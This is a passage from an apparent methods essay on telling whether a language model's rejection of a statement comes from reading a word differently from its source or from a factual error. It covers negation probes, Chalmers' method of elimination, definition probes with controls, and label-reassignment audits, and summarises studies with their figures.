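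| More than 600 | False | False | False |

The second statement is the negation of the first, so one of them must be true. A model that counts 430 people will accept the negation, while a model that rejects everything will reject it too. Accepting the negation therefore rules out a blanket habit of answering "false", though it doesn't show how the model got to 430. A milder bias may appear only when the model is unsure, so the tester also needs true and false statements about as difficult as the original.

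The negation has to be true exactly when the original is false, which makes the two statements contradictories. "The firm employed fewer than 400 people" conflicts with the original, but both are false if the firm employed 430, so a model could consistently reject both. Logicians call such statements contraries, and they are easy to write by accident. In work by Catalán Gris and Gerdes, a program negated a statement about Warlpiri, an Australian language, by changing "all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject" to "intransitive verbs do not combine with an absolutive subject". Both statements are false if some of these verbs combine with an absolutive subject and others don't.

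A bias towards the label "false" is also different from a bias towards the word "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that tended to answer "no" to questions in English however the question was phrased. This is not the same as a tendency to disagree, because answering "no" to "Is this statement false?" means accepting the statement. Asking both this and "Is this statement true?" separates the two biases.

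*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models differ in the direction of their bias. It recommends calculating a model's accuracy separately for each correct answer and looking at the lower score. A model that always answers "false" to an even mix of true and false statements has an average accuracy of 50% but a lower score of 0%. On the syntax statements, GPT-5.2 has an average of 72% and a lower score of 52%.

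The targeted paraphrases need the same check. If the model accepts "The firm had more than 500 people working for it", it should still reject the same sentence with 600 in place of 500. If it accepts both, the new phrase may have made it more likely to accept the sentence whatever the number.

### Removing the disputed term

Any replacement for a disputed word has its own meaning, which the model may also misread. Chalmers avoids this problem with what he calls the method of elimination, which is useful for words that neither side can define. He counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about a word's meaning.

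The method bans the disputed word, and the two sides then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, and the new disagreement isn't verbal, the original dispute was at least partly about facts. If they can't, it was wholly verbal, with one kind of exception. For example, two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer will probably still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to argue about once they stop using the word "planet".

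Chalmers uses "part of" to mean, roughly, that settling the new question would settle the old one. If both sides accepted the new sentence, they would agree that the original is true, and if both rejected it, they would agree that the original is false. Suppose the model has the wrong year, and the new sentence is "The firm had 95 agency workers at the end of 2024." If the model accepted this, it would count 525 people and accept the original statement. If the source turned out to be wrong about the 95, both sides would reject the original.

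Chalmers excludes questions that would settle the dispute only by settling what a word means. Two people might agree to let the president of an astronomical society decide what counts as a planet, and then disagree about who the president is. Their disagreement would be factual, but it wouldn't be about Pluto. Similarly, whether the source's glossary mentions agency workers is a factual question about a document, and the answer affects the headcount only through the meaning of "employed".

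For the firm, the tester bans "employed" and related words such as "employee", "employer" and "staff". The source can't answer questions, so the tester works out its answers from the passage. The model answers each question in a fresh conversation that includes the passage but not the original statement, so that an earlier verdict can't influence its answers.

| Question | Source | Model with the wrong year | Model with another meaning |
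|---|---|---|---|
| How many people were on the firm's payroll at the end of 2024? | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| How many agency workers did the firm have at the end of 2024? | 95 | None | 95 |
| Did these two groups together come to more than 500 people at the end of 2024? | Yes | No | Yes |

The model with the wrong year still disagrees with the source after "employed" is removed, so it disputes the fact. The other model agrees with the source on every question and disagrees only when "employed" is restored. The last question also identifies a model that has both figures right but adds them incorrectly.

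Sometimes the new questions contain a disputed word too. The model might answer that the firm had no agency workers, because the agency "had" them. The tester then bans "had" and asks how many agency workers were doing work for the firm at the end of 2024. If the model answers 95, what looked like a disagreement about the facts was also about a word. Chalmers recommends repeating the procedure whenever it is unclear whether the remaining dispute is verbal.

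He also gives a shorter method for cases where the two senses are already known. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom" and call the two abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂. If they still disagree, for instance about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, they have found a more substantial question to argue about. If they agree on everything about both abilities, they were probably only arguing about the word.

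In the firm example, employed₁ could mean "on the firm's payroll" and employed₂ "on its payroll or working there through an agency". A model that leaves agency workers out of "employed" should answer that the firm employed₁ 430 people and employed₂ 525. A model using the wrong year's figure will answer 430 to both. These definitions introduce new terms without telling the model which one matches the source's use of "employed". Labels like "group A" and "group B" are safer, because a model may treat "employed₂" as the ordinary word with a stray number attached.

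Chalmers thinks that once both sides agree about employed₁ and employed₂, little of interest usually depends on which of them should be called "employed". He makes exceptions for laws and contracts, where the meaning of a word can have serious consequences. Fact-checking is similar, because the verdict depends on how the source defines the word.

The method fails when a language has no other words for the disagreement, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If "good" were a language's only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to express their disagreement about whether an act was good, but that wouldn't show that the disagreement was verbal. A tester could meet this problem with a statement such as "The firm ought to have kept its agency workers." If the tester bans "ought", "should", "right" and similar words, there may be no way to ask what the model rejects. Chalmers expects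 such cases to be rare in English and limited to words for especially basic concepts. "Employed" isn't one of them, since we can still talk about payrolls, contracts and agencies without it.

### When a model knows the facts but doesn't use them

A model that answers all the factual questions correctly and still rejects the statement has not necessarily misread the word. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows this. The models received 2,925 descriptions that broadly fitted two similar scientists, each with a fact that ruled one of them out. One illustration describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The models saw the two names and had to choose from memory.

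Hu and colleagues also asked two separate questions about each deciding fact, one for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist 699 times. It had answered both factual questions correctly in 60.7% of those cases and both incorrectly in only 1.3%. Across eight combinations of model and setting, the share of errors made despite two correct answers ranged from 36% to 80%.

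Knowing the facts helped. Claude chose wrongly on 19.0% of the descriptions for which it had answered both factual questions correctly, and on 39.7% of the rest. The 80% figure is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made very few errors, so it doesn't mean Gemini was especially bad at using its knowledge.

The descriptions weren't built around a disputed word. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models followed a strong association, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, and failed to apply the fact that ruled it out. They present this as an interpretation of the models' answers, since they couldn't observe the models' internal processing. Whatever the mechanism, a model can give the facts when asked and still not use them in a judgment. Correct answers to the factual questions therefore rule out ignorance but don't show that the model misread the words.

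A model that guesses on two yes-or-no questions will get both right a quarter of the time, so two correct answers don't rule out ignorance. Questions that ask for a number are harder to get right by guessing. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) use a stricter rule, counting a model as knowing a fact only if it correctly answers both the original question and an independent paraphrase.

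The passage gives the firm's headcount, so the model doesn't have to remember it and should be less likely to overlook it. When Hu and colleagues put full profiles of both scientists in the prompt, Claude's errors fell from 699 to five. But models can still fail to use a fact in the prompt. In another test, the prompt contained everything needed to make an everyday decision, and four models chose wrongly 3.6% to 36.4% of the time. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Hu and colleagues designed these questions to mislead, so error rates for ordinary passages are probably lower.

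A model could make the same sort of mistake with the firm, using the payroll figure of 430 for "employed" and overlooking agency workers it would otherwise have included. To check for this, the tester can ask the model to list the groups of people who worked at the firm at the end of 2024, with their numbers, and then to judge the original statement in the same conversation. The list brings up the 95 agency workers without stating whether "employed" covers them.

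If the model still answers "false", it is probably leaving those people out because of how it reads "employed". A change to "true" is harder to interpret. The model may have overlooked them before, or the request for everyone who "worked at" the firm may have encouraged it to read "employed" more broadly.

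## Supplying a definition and asking again

In a definition probe, the model judges the same statement twice, with the same passage, once without a definition of the disputed word and once with the source's definition in the prompt. If a model rejects the statement about the firm without the definition but accepts it when the prompt defines "employed" to include agency workers, it had probably left those workers out. If it rejects the statement both times, it may have the wrong year, but several other explanations are possible.

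The tester should copy the definition from the source and leave out anything that reveals whether the statement is true. A prompt containing "Agency workers are employed, so the firm employed 525 people" would lead almost any model to accept the statement, even one that had rejected it because it put the 95 workers in the wrong year.

### Two control definitions

A verdict can also change just because new text in the prompt suggests the old answer was wrong. The tester therefore needs an irrelevant definition of the same length, to measure how often any added text changes the verdict. A different definition of the same word that makes the statement false helps show whether the model responds to the definition's content. Each definition below has 14 words.

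| Definition in the prompt | Model with another meaning | Model with the wrong year | Model that gives way to any new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | False | False | False |
| Source: "Employed" covers everyone on the firm's payroll and everyone an agency supplies to it. | True | False | True |
| Irrelevant: "Revenue" covers everything the firm earns from goods and everything it earns from services. | False | False | True |
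| Rival: "Employed" covers everyone on the firm's payroll but nobody an agency supplies to it. | False | False | True |

Suppose the model answers "true" in 18 of 20 runs with the source definition, 2 of 20 with the irrelevant definition, and none with the rival definition or no definition. The content of the source definition then raises the rate of "true" answers by about 80 percentage points (18/20 − 2/20), rather than the 90 given by comparing it with no definition.

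Controls matter most when "true" and "false" are the only verdicts, because a model that wrongly answered "false" will be correct whenever it changes its answer. On a question with four options, a model that abandons a wrong answer at random has only a one in three chance of picking the right one.

Both controls have precedents. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, studied why worked examples in a prompt sometimes make models less accurate. The examples made the prompts five to eight times longer, so Ovcharov also tried random text of the same length. In Llama 3.3 70B, the random text alone changed the model's internal state 79% as much as the examples did. This measures internal change, not verdicts, and Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in more than length. A real definition of another word is a closer match to the definition being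 tested than random text is.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models label online messages as toxic, hateful or offensive using rival definitions. Narrow definitions made the models apply the label too rarely, by about 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest ones made them apply it too often, by about 9 to 13. So the models responded to what the definitions covered. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they used, so it did not indicate when a definition was wrong.

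The rest of the prompt has to stay fixed, because other sentences can undo a definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for 870 pairs of words. If "letter" should mean "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". The instruction raised the average probability of such a completion from 0% to 59%. But adding one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made the usual word the more likely completion again. That sentence had almost no effect when the prompt contained no redefinition. Similarly, a line elsewhere in the firm's report that contrasts "employees" with "agency workers" could weaken the source definition, so that line should appear in every version of the prompt or in none.

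### Why a changed verdict is stronger evidence

If the verdict changes with the source definition but not with the controls, a disagreement about meaning is the most likely explanation. The main alternative is that the definition led the model to account for agency workers it had overlooked. The tester can check for this by instead defining "agency worker" as "a person whom an agency pays and sends to work elsewhere", which mentions the group without specifying whether the firm employs its members.

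An unchanged verdict has many more possible causes, including a factual mistake, a mixture of errors and a faulty answer key. The model may also have failed to use the definition, or the definition may not settle the case.

A changed verdict can be much stronger evidence than an unchanged one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that supplying the source's definition changes the verdict in half of all disagreements about meaning and in 5% of factual ones. A changed verdict is then ten times as likely if the disagreement is about meaning (50% against 5%), while an unchanged verdict is only about twice as likely if the disagreement is factual (95% against 50%).

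Half may be too high an estimate for some tasks. In the study by Casanova and colleagues, adding definitions, examples or both corrected 34.8% of the mistakes that models had made when the prompt just named the label, and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Not all of these mistakes came from misreading the label, so the figures don't measure how often a definition fails to correct a misreading. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) compared expert definitions with model-written, altered and swapped ones. It found that models often relied on their own understanding of a label instead of the definition supplied, which takes further tests to detect.

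### Whether models follow an explicit redefinition

An unchanged verdict is more informative if the model usually follows the definitions it is given. Researchers have tested this with questions that give familiar symbols and words new meanings. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 1,244 such questions, which came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. People agreed with the answer key on every question in a sample. But in every family of models tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and more than half of the largest models did no better than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more heavily on what they learned in training.

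Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, made the task harder. They redefined 15 constants and a similar number of units for 19 models, and counted how often each model still gave the answer that was right before the redefinition. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, had little trouble with simple cases. When the prompt assigned a constant an unrealistic value, such as −10 for π, and asked for its first digit, the model never gave the first digit of the usual value.

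Swapping constants caused far more errors. One prompt redefined π as Planck's constant and asked for the surface area of the Earth. On the 15 hardest multiple-choice questions of this kind, the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters gave the answer that was correct before the swap 3, 11 and 14 times, respectively. This trend may partly be because a small model that never learned the original answer can't fall back on it. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode reduced such answers only slightly.

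The small Llama models also often refused to use the new value. On free-response questions with no examples in the prompt, refusals made up 56% of the 8-billion-parameter model's completely wrong responses and 1% of the largest model's. A tester who records only whether the verdict changed could mistake a refusal for a factual disagreement.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found that two newer models, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra, followed the stated meaning on 95.0% and 99.8% of the 2023 questions. When the prompt left out the redefinition, both used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition accounts for the difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the redefinition on only 63.0% of the questions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

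This model answered 93.2% of questions about the jargon of online communities correctly when the prompt included the community's own definition, so the 63.0% doesn't mean that it ignores a third of all definitions. A definition of "employed" that includes agency workers is more like those community definitions than like a new value for π. A tester should therefore measure how often a model follows definitions of the kind used in the probe.

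### Familiar words with local meanings

The redefinition questions were a preliminary check. Wu and Xiao mainly wanted to know what happens when a document gives a familiar word a special meaning and the model doesn't see the definition. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Question set | Source of the local meanings |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | Vocabulary they invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group |
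| Contracts | CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts |
| Reddit | Glossaries of 35 online communities |
| Exchange | Documentation of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange |

GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and two versions of DeepSeek Flash answered the questions, though not every model answered every set. A model had written each question, its four options and its answer key.

The synthetic set is the most informative about the cause of errors, because Wu and Xiao decided in advance whether each term would be a common word with a new meaning, an invented word or a word in its usual sense. Without definitions, two models made these errors on the same 456 questions:

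| Kind of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong | GPT-6-astra, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, redefined | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual sense | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Redefined common words caused more errors than invented words, which fits the idea that models fall back on a meaning they already know. If unfamiliarity were the problem, invented words should have caused more. An invented word has no usual meaning to mislead a model, and its context may suggest the right one. "Employed" carries the same risk as the redefined words, since nothing about it would prompt a reader to look up a definition.

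### The source's definition and the model's own

Wu and Xiao then tried three kinds of definition. The first was the source's original wording. The second, the drafted gloss, was a short explanation that a model wrote from the source. The third, the prior gloss, was an explanation by the model answering the questions, which was given the general subject but not the source. The table below gives the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash on the synthetic questions and of V4.1 Flash on the other two sets. The brackets show how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

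| Question set | No definition | Source definition | Drafted gloss | Prior gloss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 761 questions | 69.9% | 96.6% (209, 6) | 94.9% (196, 6) | 70.8% (86, 79) |
| Reddit glossary terms, 851 | 65.7% | 93.2% (243, 9) | 79.0% (171, 58) | 61.6% (82, 117) |
| Exchange, 250 | 67.2% | 94.0% (70, 3) | 76.0% (42, 20) | 74.0% (40, 23) |

The source definition corrected 209 of the 229 errors on the synthetic questions, or 91%. The prior gloss corrected 86 but introduced 79 new errors, a net gain of seven correct answers out of 761.

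Asking a model to define its own terms does little to fix a misreading, because the definition comes from the same knowledge as the error. If a model takes "employed" to mean having a contract with the firm, it will probably write that definition, apply it, and still leave the 95 agency workers out of its count. It can't work out from general knowledge that this source includes them. Defining the term first may also make the answer worse, because it can lead the model to apply the usual meaning when the question's context might have led it to the source's meaning.

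Like the source definition, the prior gloss adds an explanation of the disputed term to the prompt. It changed whether 165 synthetic answers were correct, but it didn't make the model much more accurate. So the large gain from the source definition can't come merely from adding an explanation.

Some of that gain may come from matching words, though. Simply picking the option that shared the most words with the drafted gloss gave the keyed answer on 69% of the 456 synthetic questions. On 180 questions where this kind of matching found no clue in any of the three texts, accuracy was 61.7% without a definition, 91.1% with the source definition and 54.4% with the prior gloss. The source definition still helped a lot, although other clues could have remained.

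Drafted definitions worked nearly as well as the source entries on invented vocabulary, but much worse on the Reddit and exchange questions. A tester who paraphrases a definition to make it clearer may therefore change its effect. The comparison may favour the original wording, though, because the model that wrote the Reddit and exchange questions had seen the source entries.

Asking a model to define words beforehand can still help a tester decide which one it may be misreading. Casanova and colleagues asked models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and compared the explanations with each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate, with a moderate correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets.

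Wu and Xiao measured the distance in meaning between prior glosses and source definitions. This distance almost perfectly separated their redefined words from the words in their usual sense, but it was worse at predicting individual errors. Its correlation with how often the source definition corrected answers about a term was only 0.30 on the synthetic set and about 0.10 on Reddit and the exchange. Even very different definitions can give the same verdict on a particular case.

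### Definitions in contracts

Contracts are a more realistic test because their writers often define ordinary words in one clause and use them in another. In a distribution agreement from CUAD, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Wu and Xiao asked whether the distributor must report the use of a similar name that isn't on the list. According to the answer key, it doesn't have to, because the duty covers only the listed names. GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly when given it.

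The same clause can supply a statement for a true-or-false test: "The reporting clause does not require the distributor to report a similar name that is missing from Exhibit A." A model that takes "Trademarks" to include similar names will answer "false". Adding the contract's definition should change the answer to "true". The answer should stay "false" if the added definition is an irrelevant one from the same contract, or a rival one under which "Trademarks" includes any name customers could confuse with a listed one.

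If the results follow this pattern, the model misread "Trademarks", though the reporting clause alone gave it little basis for the right reading. This is common when software shows a model only a few passages from a long document. In experiments on these contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

A trademark lawyer might also dispute the answer key. Using a confusingly similar name can infringe a listed trademark, and the reporting clause could be read to cover that. The definition specifies which names are Trademarks, but arguably not what counts as unauthorised use of one. A tester would need to define unauthorised use as well before calling the model's answer a misreading.

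Definitions helped much less with contracts overall than in the synthetic set. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 contract questions, chosen to include more hard ones than a random sample would. Supplying the contract's definition raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. With the definition, the model corrected 163 of its 320 errors (51%) but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

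Wu and Xiao suggest several reasons why 157 errors remained. A definition may refer to another part of the contract, as in one question whose answer depended on a redacted exhibit. The extracted definition may be incomplete, the question may be faulty, or the model may apply the definition incorrectly. A model sorted the errors by apparent cause, attributing 53 to the usual meaning overriding the definition, 39 to faulty questions, 35 to missing relations and 15 to inadequate definitions. Wu and Xiao consider these labels inconclusive, so the 53 cases are only a rough sign of how often the model kept its old reading.

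The type of question also made a large difference. On a separate set of 671 questions written around the definitions themselves, supplying the contract's wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. Many of the questions behind the 51% repair rate probably needed information that the definition didn't contain, so that rate doesn't mean that models misapply half of all contract definitions.

The answer keys are the study's main weakness. Two models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both supported the key on 18 synthetic questions and 13 contract questions, but on only 3 from Reddit and 5 from the exchange. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions, mostly ones where the models' check had found disagreement. The sources supported the key on 10 questions, 14 questions were invalid or lacked enough support, and 3 were borderline. One invalid question treated removing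 something as compulsory when the contract only allowed it.

The researcher chose mostly doubtful cases, so the share of bad answer keys in the whole collection is unknown. Removing the 14 bad questions hardly changed the main rankings, but nobody has reviewed most of the rest. The synthetic results are more trustworthy than those from Reddit and the exchange, where many questions seem to have more than one defensible answer.

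The study also doesn't show how often missing definitions cause errors in ordinary use. ContractNLI, an existing test of whether contracts support given statements, is closer to the task of judging the firm. Adding definitions to that test raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Most of the test's statements may not depend on exactly what a defined term covers.

### Errors that repetition and confidence do not reveal

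Running a definition probe only when a model seems unsure can miss many errors. Wu and Xiao tested this approach by asking DeepSeek V4 Flash each of the 761 synthetic questions once at temperature zero, then ten more times with random sampling. The first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of these (41%), the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times. A majority vote among the ten answers was still wrong on 142 of the 229.

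On another 61 of those questions, all ten sampled answers were right, which is surprising because a model that consistent should usually be right at temperature zero too. The two kinds of run may have differed in some way besides randomness, so it is safer to treat the 41% as approximate.

Wu and Xiao used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a warning sign picks out errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties usually counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every wrong answer ranks above every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a model reports 30% and 10% doubt about two wrong answers, and 20% and 5% about two right ones. The wrong answer has the higher doubt in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

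The warning signs here were disagreement among the ten answers and low stated confidence. The AUROC figures below cover 456 of the 761 questions.

| Kind of word | First answers wrong | Same wrong answer ten times | Majority still wrong | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, redefined | 168 of 461 | 74 (44%) | 110 (65%) | 0.557 | 0.463 |
| Invented word | 40 of 158 | 12 (30%) | 23 (58%) | 0.641 | 0.715 |
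| Word in its usual sense | 21 of 142 | 7 (33%) | 9 (43%) | 0.603 | 0.644 |
| All | 229 of 761 | 93 (41%) | 142 (62%) | 0.616 | 0.617 |

For redefined common words, neither sign was clearly better than chance. This makes sense if the model interprets the word in a fixed way, because the wording would then not make its answer uncertain.

Confidence can be much more useful on other questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.920 for a DeepSeek model and 0.959 for a Claude Sonnet model, whose mistakes included some about a boxer and the history of ambulances. Agreement among repeated answers did worse, at 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are imprecise because each model made fewer than ten errors, but they are far above those for redefined words.

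Supplying the definition may also make confidence more informative. Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a model that reports a confidence score with its answers. On the synthetic questions, the AUROC of that score was 0.643 without a definition and 0.815 with a drafted gloss. The gloss also cut Jev's error rate from 41.8% to 4.6%, so the two AUROCs are based on different sets of errors, and the errors that remained may simply have been easier to flag.

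Asking a second model is also a weak safeguard. DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. If both models reject a statement, both may be using the ordinary sense of a word that the source has redefined.

A tester with an answer key can use a small model to choose which questions to examine first. Wu and Xiao gave Qwen2.5-7B each synthetic question without the definition and recorded how little probability it assigned to the keyed answer. This score predicted DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of 0.848. The AUROC was higher, at 0.921, on questions that used words in their usual sense, so the score measures how hard a question is and can't show that a word caused the error.

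## Checking whether the model applies the definition

If a model still answers "false" after the tester supplies the source's definition, it may dispute a fact, such as the year, or it may not be applying the definition. The tester has to check that the model applies the definition before calling the disagreement factual.

The tester has to see how the model sorts cases whose facts nobody disputes. Asking it to repeat the definition isn't enough, because a model can state that agency workers count as employed and still leave them out when it judges the next case.

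### Models that define a concept and then misuse it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

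Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A small set of questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore be enough to show that a person has understood a concept. Let f\*(x) be 1 if x is a correct use of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and let f(x) be the model's judgment of x. The model has "potemkin understanding" if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in the keystone but f(x) ≠ f\*(x) for some other x.

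Their keystone was a definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, generating new ones under constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit. The Potemkin rate counts only concepts that the model had defined correctly:

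Potemkin rate = (wrong answers) / (all answers).

Classification was a yes-or-no task, so a model that guesses is wrong half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for this task, which gives guessing a score of 1. The second column below shows the error rate before doubling.

| Model | Classifying, Potemkin rate | Classifying, share wrong | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
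| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them, so a correct definition proves less about people than the theory assumes. It also criticises the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but these examples don't measure how often people make such mistakes.

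The post's third complaint is that doubling makes the numbers look worse and makes them harder to interpret. This is fair for classification, where 0.55 means that 28% of the answers were wrong. But the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues hadn't doubled, so its failure rate of about 20% for those tasks should be about 40%.

Some of the answer keys are also open to argument. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists judged which biases the posts showed. If a model's answer differs from the key on whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy, the model may understand the term but disagree with the scientist's judgement.

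Asking a model to recite a definition is a poor test by itself if models that pass can still get a quarter of yes-or-no questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found that models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes a test in which models produced an example of a concept, or something that wasn't an example, and later judged what they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. A misreading should affect a model's answers consistently, so if a model calls something a slant rhyme when writing it and denies this when judging it, no single reading of "slant rhyme" explains both answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in another test, where models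 wrote and answered new questions about a concept and then graded the answers. About 33% of o3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent, compared with about 23% of GPT-4o's.

All these models are now dated, and the study concerns definitions they already knew. The source's definition of "employed" may be new to the model and conflict with what it learned in training, so testing whether a model follows a supplied definition requires a different experiment.

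### Attaching definitions to other labels

In most tests, a model that follows the definition of "riot" gives the same answers as one that relies on the word's ordinary meaning. A reassignment audit distinguishes the two by attaching each definition to a different label. If the definition of a riot is attached to the label "assassination", a model that follows the definitions should label a clash between two crowds "assassination".

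Suppose there are J categories, and label ℓ_j originally belongs to definition d_j. The audit replaces the codebook with

D_π = {(ℓ_π(j), d_j) : j = 1, …, J}, where π(j) ≠ j for every j.

The permutation π rearranges the labels so that none keeps its own definition. If people placed a text in category j, the answer ℓ_π(j) agrees with the reassigned definition, and ℓ_j agrees with the original label.

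Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran this audit on reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. These are the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten rearrangements with 1,000 texts of each kind:

| Texts | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
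|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

The model followed the reassigned definitions about as often as it would have by chance, which is 12.5% of the time for the eight protest labels and 8.3% for the twelve violence labels. On the Pakistani reports and the manifestos, most of its answers matched neither the reassigned definition nor the original label, so the rearranged definitions may have confused the model more often than it kept to the old meanings.

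Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples, didn't solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on texts that people had labelled with the original codebooks. Both models became more accurate under those codebooks, but in the audit they kept the original label more often on all three kinds of text, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Both followed the reassigned definitions less often on protests, and the only reliable improvement was about 2 points for Llama on manifestos. One would expect this from training on the old labels, but it means that a model's high accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show that it will follow a source with a different definition.

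Changing the labels on worked examples had a much larger effect. Mishra and colleagues put labelled examples in the prompt, each similar to the text to be classified. When they reassigned the definitions but kept the old labels on the examples, Mistral's weighted F1 against the reassigned definitions was between 0.021 and 0.025. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to between 0.485 and 0.704. Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a category or includes texts that don't belong.

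Some of that improvement may come from copying the labels of the retrieved examples. In a separate comparison with the original labels, Mishra and colleagues took the most common label among the retrieved examples as the answer, without using a language model. On the manifestos and the Pakistani reports, this gave 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral gained from the examples. A model can therefore appear to follow a new definition when it is copying the examples' labels.

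Examples can also override a correct definition. With the original definitions in the prompt, swapping two common labels in the examples cut Mistral's score on the Pakistani reports from 0.774 to 0.455. If a prompt about the invented firm includes a solved example in which another firm's agency workers aren't counted as employed, the model may follow that example instead of the source's definition of "employed". The tester should remove or correct the example before drawing conclusions from a "false" verdict.

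### Accuracy without adherence

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to classify what one political actor did to another under demanding rules. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one after negotiations as yielding. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average score from 0.457 to 0.633. But when the researchers swapped the labels, the models scored only 0.064 to 0.191 against the new definitions, depending on the prompting method.

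Reversing the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels. Accuracy only rose from 61.9% to 62.5%, because nearly as many labels became wrong as became correct.

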